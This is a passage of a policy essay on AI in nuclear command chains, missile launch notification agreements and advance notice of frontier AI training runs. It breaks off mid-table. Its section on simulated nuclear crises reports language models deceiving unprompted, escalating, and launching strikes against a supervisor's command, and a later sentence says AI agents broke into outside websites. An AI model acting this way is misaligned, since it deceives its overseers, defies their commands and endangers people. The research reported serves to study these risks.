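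Her rule also depends on what counts as starting an attack. If an officer tells a program to defend a network by any means, and days later the program breaks into a Chinese server to stop an intrusion, it is unclear whether a human started that attack. Jiang describes a similar danger, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates.

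Human control does not prevent honest mistakes about targets either. Nuclear command, control and communications networks are spread out and share satellites, cables and other equipment with civilian and conventional military users, so an officer could approve an attack on what looks like an ordinary communications link and unknowingly cut a nuclear one. Jiang wants the two sides to work out how to recognise and spare this shared equipment. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese participant in the dialogue, is less hopeful. In his reply to Sisson's earlier framework, he wrote that it is often technically impossible to tell nuclear from conventional delivery systems, because the same missiles, bombers and satellite channels are used for both.

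Jiang's third request is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The history of the dialogue suggests that agreeing on one will be hard. Participants found early on that the lack of common definitions limited how well they understood each other, according to Brookings (2025). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American half of their response, explains that each side wrote its own list of definitions. The lists help each side see what the other means, but they do not commit the two sides to a shared meaning.

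Finally, Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, separate from the channel Trump and Xi agreed on. One government could use it to tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Chinese officials have left the existing military line unanswered before. Even a prompt call might not be believed, because an attacker trying to gain time would also claim an accident. The claim would be more believable if the caller shut down the AI program involved or handed over technical details that helped the victim expel it.

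### From sensor to launch

Leaders rarely face nuclear use as a single dramatic choice. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes it as the intended end of a long process involving many interdependent systems. A leader may have days or weeks. If his country launches on warning, meaning that it fires before the enemy's missiles land, he may have minutes. AI could enter at each step:

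1. *Sensors.* Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. AI can filter out noise and combine the signals from many instruments. It can also produce detections of things that are not there, one of several problems that War on the Rocks raises about AI in nuclear decisions. The Lima promise does not apply.
2. *Warning.* An officer or a program declares that the signals amount to an attack. AI can do this faster than a person. China is building early warning that would let it launch on warning, which gives it more reason to use AI to process the data, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*. The Lima promise does not apply here either, although an unintended war could begin with a false warning.
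3. *Assessment.* Officers judge whether the warning is real, who fired and at what. AI can search intelligence reports for signs that support or contradict the alarm, and an enemy can try to corrupt those reports. Lima leaves this step alone too.
4. *Options.* Planners give the leader a list of possible responses. AI can match weapons to targets, estimate deaths and rank the choices. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association notes that some advocates want automation to help commanders, up to and including the president, with nuclear choices. Lima does not cover the list, though a leader with six minutes will seldom pick something that is not on it.
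5. *Order.* The leader chooses, and his staff authenticate the order and send it. The Lima promise applies here and requires a human choice. AI could still route the message around damaged links without breaking it.
6. *Launch.* Crews check the order and fire. Software could replace them, or steer an unmanned submarine with a nuclear weapon on board. Lima arguably allows both, since the leader has already decided. Jiang wants the two countries to explore a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons, starting with the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.

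The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France already covers all nuclear warning and command systems, so extending human control to them would add little to US commitments but much to China's.

AI can also spread along the chain without anyone deciding that it should. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across all the armed forces and use AI to interpret the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this network. A program bought to sort drone footage could then end up supplying information to nuclear warning and command systems.

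Sceptics think the worry is overdone. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed to let AI make nuclear decisions would soon lose the power to do so, and that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such power, and the article cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System", a command structure that codifies this reluctance. The argument is convincing about the launch order, but it doesn't show that the warning or the list of options will stay free of machine error, since a leader can let software prepare both without giving up any formal power.

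### What a person adds to a machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, especially when the machine has usually been right and time is short. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) identifies it as common ground for the United States and China, because neither country's military can assume that its officers are immune.

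On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko signalled the launch of five American missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report a confirmed strike. He refused because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The Arab News article *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts that the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches, and credits Petrov with preventing a retaliatory strike. That is hard to prove, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, but Petrov believed that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had passed the alarm on.

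Petrov had no better sensor data than the computer, but he had an idea of what an attack should look like, which nobody had built into the system, and he was willing to break a rule.

An invented example shows how much depends on such outside knowledge. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years. If $p$ is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is right is

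$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p+0.001\,(1-p)}$$

In quiet times $p$ might be one in a million, and only about one alarm in a thousand would then be correct. In a severe crisis $p$ might be one in a thousand, and about half of the same system's alarms would be correct. Neither figure can be calculated from a specified detection rate of 99% alone.

An officer whose screen shows only the word "attack" satisfies a rule that requires a human in the process but adds almost no protection, because he cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. If he always approves, he passes on every mistake the machine makes. If he always refuses, the system might as well be switched off. He could approve in a crisis and refuse in quiet times, but the leader can do that without him.

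Suppose a second system is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. If both systems give the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 50% even in quiet times, and to 99.9% in the crisis. But if the second system uses the same satellite images and repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance in quiet times is only about 0.2%. Software that merges all the sensor readings into a single verdict can therefore leave officers worse off, unless they can still look at each source separately.

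Automation bias wastes good evidence in much the same way. Over thirty years, this hypothetical system would give about 11 false alarms. An officer who checks every alarm against separate evidence and spots nine in ten of the false ones would let about one through. If he followed the same written procedure but deferred to the system four times out of five, he would let about nine through.

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for the opposite danger, a surprise attack that killed its leaders before they could order a reply. By most published accounts, leaders could activate it in a crisis, and it then monitored sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether contact with the high command had failed. If both conditions held, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts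 differ on how far the system could run without the crew. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 discussion with two former American arms control officials, says that the United States does not need an automated chain of command but that Russia does.

If the crew did make the final decision to launch, Perimeter literally kept a human in control. But those officers would have been underground, cut off from their government, with little information except that the machine's conditions had been met. Their position would have been similar to that of the officer with one word on his screen.

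A shared definition would have to exclude arrangements like that. Sun distinguishes systems in which a person must approve each action ("in the loop"), systems in which a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop") and systems with no person at all. He warns that the human role in many approved designs is only symbolic, yet he would accept either of the first two types for nuclear command. His test would therefore allow a missile force that fires unless somebody stops it, though most people would surely read the Lima statement as ruling that out.

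Jiang writes in his May paper that the principle is meant to stop other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions and so to secure the leadership's "absolute control". That protects a leader against rogue officers as well as rogue software, but it does not protect an officer like Petrov, who helped by not doing what the rules required. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that armed forces avoid disaster partly because soldiers exercise independent judgment in very narrow circumstances, and that autonomous systems could remove those people. Nuclear states use authenticated orders and limit how much of the force one compromised post can reach, and some also require more than one party to commit the force. Commanders readily accept protection against forged orders but often resist checks on their own orders. A definition that two leaders negotiate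 is likely to leave out such checks too.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

To learn how current AI would behave if officers relied on it for assessments or options, researchers have had language models play national leaders. In a 2024 study summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, Rivera and colleagues tested five models. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful moves remained more common than violent ones. In 2025 Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models. Some deceived without being told to, some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's command, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

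In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports a more elaborate experiment at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash commanded rival nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was changed knew that it was unintended.

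The models bluffed and reasoned at length about each other's beliefs. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the violence. Payne found no sign that a taboo on nuclear weapons restrained them.

Time pressure reversed the results. Payne's win rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. Payne writes that one model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A government that tested an advisory system only in unhurried scenarios might learn very little about how it would behave after a missile warning, when time is short.

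Jiang cites a King's College study, evidently Payne's, for the claim that models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, which would be 20 of the tournament's 21 games. Payne's summary describes *strategic* nuclear attack as rare. Both can be true if most of the use was more limited, such as a demonstration shot or a battlefield strike. Quoting the 95% figure without this distinction could mislead readers.

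With 21 games, each comparison rests on a few results, and two or three different outcomes would have changed the ranking. The games required a winner, and most ended in a knockout, which may have rewarded aggression. No model faced real consequences or a human superior who could overrule it. Developers have since released stronger models. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known human reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues made one such comparison in 2024 and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but the models they tested are even older.

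Nobody is planning to give a chatbot the authority to order a nuclear strike, so the experiments have little bearing on that decision. They are more relevant to the list of options a leader receives. A model that never proposes backing down would leave that choice off the list, and the leader might not notice.

### Secrecy, speed and proof

The secrecy of NC3 keeps foreign inspectors out, and Kahl gives two reasons why AI software is also difficult to find. The same cyber tools can run on both military and civilian networks, and an observer can hardly distinguish a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not.

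Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could measure the neutrons a warhead gave off, but Fujimoto and Benz note that no comparable measurement exists for the harm an AI system might do. Researchers can partly decode what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Even if verification were easy, some officers would object on military grounds. Chinese and American writers have long expected fighting to become too fast for people, an idea CNAS (2021) traced to Chinese talk of a battlefield "singularity" and American talk of "hyperwar". AI could also make nuclear threats more effective, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). Payne summarises their earlier experiments as finding that automation may make such threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government that believed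 this would have a reason to refuse any limit on automating the launch step.

The argument from speed is weaker for warning and assessment. Faster software can give officers and the leader more time to decide, provided they don't use the minutes saved to launch earlier. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts think a policy of never using nuclear weapons first would help more, because a state that waits for an attack to land needs a simpler command system and faces less time pressure. That position was long easy for China to hold, but it is becoming harder as China acquires the ability to launch on warning, which is useful only to a government that might act within minutes.

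Jiang concedes that his measures fall "far short" of verifiable assurances. Still, governments could offer several kinds of partial evidence without opening their command centres:

- **Published doctrine and law.** A US bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require human oversight of all processes that inform and execute a nuclear launch, and would deny money to fully autonomous systems. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) recommends it as a confidence-building measure towards China. A spending ban is better evidence than a speech, because Congress can audit it and breaking it is illegal. China has no independent legislature that could make a similar promise equally credible.
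- **Exchanged procedures.** Kahl suggests that the two sides share their principles for testing military AI and documents on the process, but no code. A Chinese expert could then ask whether American testers use deadlines, corrupted data or sensors that disagree. He would learn what the rules are, though not whether anyone follows them.
- **Exercises.** Kahl also proposes notice of exercises that involve AI, with an account afterwards of the safety lessons, and Sun proposes joint crisis simulations. Officers from both countries could face the same invented warning on an invented network. Each side would see how long the other's officers took, what they asked to see and whether a junior officer could halt the process.
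- **Internal reviews.** Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to re-examine its safeguards with AI in mind. Jiang likewise wants each side to strengthen its own reviews and share what it can discuss openly.

A review could measure automation bias directly by inserting false alarms into drills and counting how many the officers catch. No government would publish its score, because a poor one would show an enemy that its officers are easy to fool. But two governments could exchange the method, and each could then use it to find the kind of failure that foreign inspectors would miss.

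These measures reveal little and provide little proof that a government is keeping its promise. They are most useful to governments that already want to keep it but might otherwise break it by accident, and they offer almost no protection against deliberate cheating.

Some analysts doubt that governments will get even this far. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped that the official dialogue could define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the dialogue's next phase. Bureaucracy is another obstacle. According to Reuters, one department of China's Foreign Ministry handles both AI and nuclear arms control, while Washington divides responsibility among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

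Perry World House is more optimistic. It argues that slow military adoption leaves time for agreement, and notes that AI's commercial origins help because its standards and testing practices are already partly public, so treaty drafters can refer to them more easily than to those of a secret programme. Slow adoption also favours rules about organisations over rules about models, because a requirement that two officers compare independent sensors will still make sense after several generations of software, while a rule about a named model or a level of computing power may not.

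The argument about time gives much less support to Sisson's rule on cyberattacks. An attacker can use a new hacking agent without rebuilding his own command system, and OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites although no armed force had adopted them. The two governments may have years to agree on what a warning officer must see, but they probably have much less time to agree on who may attack the network that supplies his information.

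## Missile launch notices as a precedent

Since 1971, nuclear rivals have promised to notify each other before certain missile launches, so that warning officers do not mistake a test for an attack. These promises provide more than fifty years of evidence on whether states will give an opponent advance notice of sensitive activities.

### From the 1971 accidents agreement to the 1988 text

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces missile launch notices to a US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Article 4 of the agreement requires each country to announce a planned missile launch in advance if the missile will travel beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. The article sets no deadline for the notice and does not specify its contents.

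In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of all test launches of long-range and intermediate-range missiles, whatever their direction. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss such steps separately from a full arms treaty, and talks broke off the next year. The talks resumed under Mikhail Gorbachev, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, where translators and experts would exchange such notices.

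By the spring of 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had very similar wording on launch notices in the draft of START, their treaty on strategic weapons. In mid-May the United States proposed moving the passage into a separate agreement, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The foreign ministers signed that agreement on 31 May, while START was not signed until 1991.

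The US–Soviet launch notification agreement (1988) has six short articles. It covers every launch of a land-based intercontinental missile (ICBM) or a long-range missile built for submarines (SLBM), including tests within the country's own territory. The launching country must send notice through the two centres at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a submarine launch, it has to name only a body of water or one quarter of an ocean as the launch area. It must give coordinates for the impact area but can make that area as large as it likes.

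Suppose the United States announces on Monday that it will fire a missile from California on Wednesday into a specified circle in the Pacific. It may then launch on any day from Wednesday to Saturday, or cancel, without sending another notice. When Russian sensors detect the missile, they show where it was launched and, within minutes, roughly where it will land. Russian officers can check both against the notice, so they do not have to trust the Americans. The United States might disguise one attacking missile with a false notice, but not the hundreds that a first strike would need.

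The agreement doesn't require either side to disclose the type of missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the test. It provides for consultations but not for inspectors or penalties. It has no end date, and either side can leave on 12 months' written notice.

Later attempts to go beyond the 1988 agreement either lapsed or were never carried out. START required each side to name the missile type and share the data that the missile transmitted in flight, but those provisions lapsed in December 2009. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile. The 1988 agreement could not have prevented this mistake because Norway is not a party. By most accounts Norway had told Moscow about the rocket, but the message never reached the radar crew. Partly in response to such scares, the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a joint centre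 in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share warning data around the clock. The talks stalled over funding, liability, tax and American missile defences, and the centre never opened.

### Notices between other states

Russia wanted a similar arrangement with China because Chinese long-range tests tended to fly towards Russian territory. Putin told President George W. Bush in 2008 that Russia's foreign minister was working on one, and the two countries signed it in October 2009. It covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km, but only those flying broadly north and west from China or east and south from Russia, in directions the agreement lists. It also covers rockets that carry satellites. Each side sends a second message within 48 hours after the launch, and both keep all messages confidential.

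The agreement also lets each side leave some launches unannounced, one during the first five years and two a year after that. This probably made it easier for China to sign, since it did not have to announce its most sensitive tests. But it also makes the notices less useful, because a Russian officer who sees an unannounced missile cannot take the lack of notice as a sign that something is wrong.

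| Agreement | Launches it covers | Notice due | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Missiles leaving national territory towards the other side | "In advance" | No end date |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | All ICBMs and SLBMs | 24 hours before | No end date |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | No period in the text | No end date |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Renews itself unless a side withdraws |
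| Russia–China, 2009 | Missiles over 2,000 km in range, in listed directions, and space rockets | 24 hours before | December 2030 |

The Hague Code of Conduct was an attempt to make the practice global. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and 145 states take part. They promise to report annually on their missile and space programmes and to give notice before each launch, including the general class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction.

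China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not joined the code. Chinese officials argue that established missile powers wrote it to suit themselves, that it neglects developing countries with space programmes, and that the subject belongs at the United Nations. The first objection has some basis, since members of a group that restricts missile exports wrote the first draft, and that group has refused to admit China.

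The United States was slow to honour the code. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the Americans were not doing the same. The United States started in 2010. Even then, it promised to announce only "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*.

### China's Pacific tests of 2024 and 2026

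According to *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (Liang, 2026), after two tests over the Pacific in 1980, China aimed its long-range missile tests at targets in its own west for more than forty years, often without announcing them. On 25 September 2024, it fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the South Pacific and said it had told "relevant countries" beforehand.

The United States, France, Australia and New Zealand had received a notice. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) adds Japan to the list and says that the notice came less than 24 hours ahead. But Japan said at the time that it had received no warning, according to SpaceWar. The disagreement may come from a navigation warning about "space debris" in three areas of sea, which China sent to Japan's coast guard two days before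 the launch, according to IDSA's *China Military Digest* (2024). The warning was enough to keep ships away, but it didn't mention a missile and gave radar operators no useful information.

A Pentagon spokeswoman called the notice to Washington "a step in the right direction", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Hails Early Notice of China ICBM Test to Avoid Miscalculation* (2024). Rodgers and colleagues write that all five countries later condemned how China had handled it.

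On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile about 7,300 km into the South Pacific. China gave Australia about 23 hours' notice, but the United States and Japan only a few hours. New Zealand's foreign minister also complained that his country was warned only hours before the launch. This time a US State Department spokesperson criticised the notice for lacking key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). China's defence ministry said the same notice showed the "openness and transparency" of its armed forces (Global Times, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026).

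On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice before every long-range missile test and space launch (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China called the statement politically motivated.

China had not broken a promise, though the critics were right that a few hours' notice is short by the standards of other nuclear powers. China has never joined the Hague Code, and Rodgers and colleagues appear to be mistaken that the code requires 24 hours' notice. Liang points out that its text sets no such period, although the participating states have privately recommended one. China's agreement with Russia does bind it to 24 hours. Without an agreed rule, China can call any notice generous even if its neighbours consider it inadequate.

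Japan used its few hours of notice to urge China to cancel the launch. China had also issued navigation warnings for a second launch, from the Bohai Sea, that would probably have flown over Japan. It dropped that launch, though nobody has shown that Japan's protest was the reason. Still, a notice gives other governments time to object, which gives states another reason to send it late.

### What became of the American proposals

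The United States has asked China for a standing arrangement several times. At talks in November 2023, American officials proposed launch notices, a crisis hotline and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department told the Senate that by May 2024 China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive reply. In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, in the same magazine, her colleague Mallory Stewart described launch notices as about as "minimal" as a proposal could be and noted that China already exchanged them with Russia. In July 2024 China tied arms control talks to American arms sales to Taiwan.

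After the 2026 test, the State Department again asked for a "regularized notification arrangement" (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026, *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. It could cover launch notices, though their declaration does not mention them.

Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons for China's reluctance. American intelligence could use a notice to know when to watch. American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory, so China would gain little from hearing about them. Notices would also draw attention to how often China tests. In 2021 it fired more ballistic missiles in tests than the rest of the world combined. Some in Beijing also fear that the United States would take more risks near China if it felt safer from accidents. Asia Society's *PLA Watch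 25* (2026) expects that public criticism will not alter Beijing's calculations while China believes that its nuclear forces are at a disadvantage.

### What still operates after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 1988 and 1971 agreements remain in force. The State Department confirmed in 2025 that the duty to give notice under the 1988 agreement did not depend on New START. Russia and China extended their own agreement in 2020 until 16 December 2030.

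Governments keep the notices confidential, so it is harder to establish whether they still send them. Russia says it kept sending them after it suspended New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It even notified Washington before attacking a Ukrainian city with its new Oreshnik missile in November 2024. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Russia and the United States still gave each other at least 24 hours' notice, according to TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*.

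There is only indirect evidence that the United States and Russia have kept sending launch notices since New START expired. Alberque and colleagues, writing in May 2026, infer compliance from the absence of accusations. Either side would see an unannounced launch and has had plenty of reasons to embarrass the other, so a violation would probably have drawn an accusation. In July, an American official told Reuters that China had fallen short of standards adopted by "all other P5 nuclear weapon states", as ThePrint reported. The P5 are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia, so the official was counting Russia among the states that had adopted the standards. He would have been less likely to do so if Russia had recently stopped sending notices.

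The agreement between India and Pakistan has a poorer record. It has survived repeated crises, but each country accuses the other of failing to announce launches. The agreement also does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace. India did not use its hotlines with Pakistan and acknowledged the launch two days later.

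### Why the notices work, and how AI differs

A missile launch is a single event with a clear beginning. The 1988 agreement defines it in only a few words, and nobody disputes whether it took place. Training an AI model takes weeks or months. Developers run small trials first, stop and restart, and keep improving the model after the main run, so two governments could honestly disagree about when training began or whether a revised model counts as new. Public release is closer to a launch, since customers usually first get access on a particular day. But a developer may use a model internally for months before that, or open it to a few partners, and either step could matter more to a rival than the public release.

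Satellites and radars will detect a long-range missile whether or not anyone announces it, so the other side would discover a missing notice at once. A public release of an AI model is at least as visible, because the rival's own citizens can read about it and often try it. Training is less visible, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are running. A government that promised to announce training runs could stay silent about one with little fear of discovery. If it did announce one, the other side could not check the notice the way it can check a missile notice against the missile's flight path.

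A launch notice also reveals little, though China's objections show that this depends on the sender. A state with many missiles in known silos loses almost nothing by naming a date and an area of ocean. China hides mobile missiles to protect a smaller arsenal, and it worries more about American ships and aircraft arriving in time to record the flight. With AI, a rival could use the date and scale of a training run to work out how far along a developer is and how much computing power it has. A few days' warning of a public release reveals much less, since the company was about to announce the model anyway, although competitors could still use those days to bring forward their own products.

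Governments also control their own missile tests, while notice about AI depends on companies. Space launches offer a partial solution. In 2010 the United States promised notice of commercial rocket launches as well as its own, and it can give this notice because companies need a government licence to launch.

The largest difference lies in what silence costs the sender. Let $q$ be the chance that an unannounced event provokes a dangerous reaction, $L$ the loss to the state that stayed silent if it does, and $I$ what that state gives up by sending a notice. It has its own reason to send one when

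$$qL > I$$

This inequality does not include detection or punishment, so the promise can hold without the openness that Coe and Vaynman think most arms control requires. For missiles, $L$ may be a nuclear war, so even a tiny $q$ is enough. $q$ depends on where the missile is heading, and China's behavior fits this. It signed an agreement with Russia, whose radars detect its missiles approaching, but did not tell Washington about tests that ended in western China. Its late notices in the Pacific also fit, because a few hours are enough to warn a radar crew but leave foreign ships little time to get into position. China has not admitted this motive, which is inferred from the pattern.

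For AI training, $q$ is close to zero because no officer has to decide within ten minutes whether a training run is an attack. The rival would like to know about the run, but the developer's government suffers no immediate harm by keeping quiet, so it would need something else in return for giving notice.

Some people think a sudden lead in AI could tempt the other side to sabotage a data centre or even strike first, so they would put $q$ higher. If they are right, a notice might make things worse. A missile notice calms its recipient by identifying the object on his screen as a test, but notice that a rival is about to train the most powerful model yet built could itself alarm him.

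## Advance notice of highly capable AI systems

By early December 2026, no government had publicly promised another that it would give notice before one of its developers trained, deployed or released a highly capable AI system. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September comes closest, but it is for use after something has gone wrong, not before a planned release. Washington had proposed a way to flag incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

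A promise of advance notice would depend on what companies tell their own governments. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, find that the leading American and Chinese developers do not currently supply even the information that an incident channel would need. Advance notice would require more from companies, because outsiders may never learn of an unannounced training run. By contrast, if a company's agents break into a hospital, the company may hear about it from the hospital.

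### What developers owe their own governments

The European Union has the most precise rule, in Articles 51 and 52 of its AI Act. The rule is based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic calculations, used to train a model. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest.

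The two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. The second condition matters more because companies reserve chips and power months ahead, so they normally know the size of a run before it starts. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also expects them to estimate it beforehand. If a company settles on 10 January on a run of $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP that will start in March, its notice is due by 24 January. If it plans a run of $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP and decides halfway through to double it, the two weeks start on the day it decides.

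The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving an estimate of compute. It need not include test results or a release date. The developer may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless for its size, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported. It has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

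These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. American and Chinese developers may therefore have to notify the European Commission of models they have not disclosed to each other's governments. The Commission must protect trade secrets, but it must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. The duties largely do not apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

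The United States briefly had something closer to advance notice. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report ongoing and planned training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, or above $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and size. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on companies' plans for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Policies made under the order then became subject to review (Camp and Bachman, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial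 Intelligence Governance*, 2025).

Trump's order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on voluntary cooperation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can volunteer access to those models for up to 30 days before they plan to give them to other trusted partners. Geo News reported that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that companies wanted 14. Under the order, the section setting out this arrangement cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences, preclearance or permits. A requirement only to give notice is none of these, so the order leaves room for one but does not create it.

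The government finalised the detailed framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks that the framework depends on official pressure and on companies believing that refusing would be worse for them than complying. Companies have reason to believe this, because in June an export control order led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models for 19 days.

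So American officials probably hear about most leading models before release, but informal pressure is a poor basis for a promise to China. A company might stop cooperating, or the next administration might stop asking. It is also unclear whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. If officials obtained a release date by promising to keep it secret, they would have to renegotiate with the company before telling Beijing.

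Congress could provide a firmer basis for advance notice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model. None of the bills was law on 4 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and six companies set dates for hiring outside auditors and convening board committees under a voluntary accord. The milestones did not include notice of a release.

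State laws are further along. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. California requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it is deployed. The developer must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The European rule mostly doesn't cover internal use. But California's summaries go to a state office, and the state cannot make commitments to China on behalf of the United States.

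China has compulsory filing, though for a different purpose. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules set no compute threshold, focus heavily on the content a model might produce, and exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. The administration has recently added requirements on tracing models and guarding against loss of control, Lee and Hedlin write. The Chinese government could surely obtain a training schedule by asking for it, but several ministries share oversight and no single specialised body exists to collect such information.

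### What a compute threshold catches

Most of these laws use compute because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The time a run needs to pass a threshold of $C$ operations is

$$t=\frac{C}{N\,p\,u}$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ the operations each can perform per second and $u$ the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed without interruption. It performs $4\times10^{19}$ operations a second.

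| Training compute | Time on this cluster | Where the number matters |
|---|---|---|
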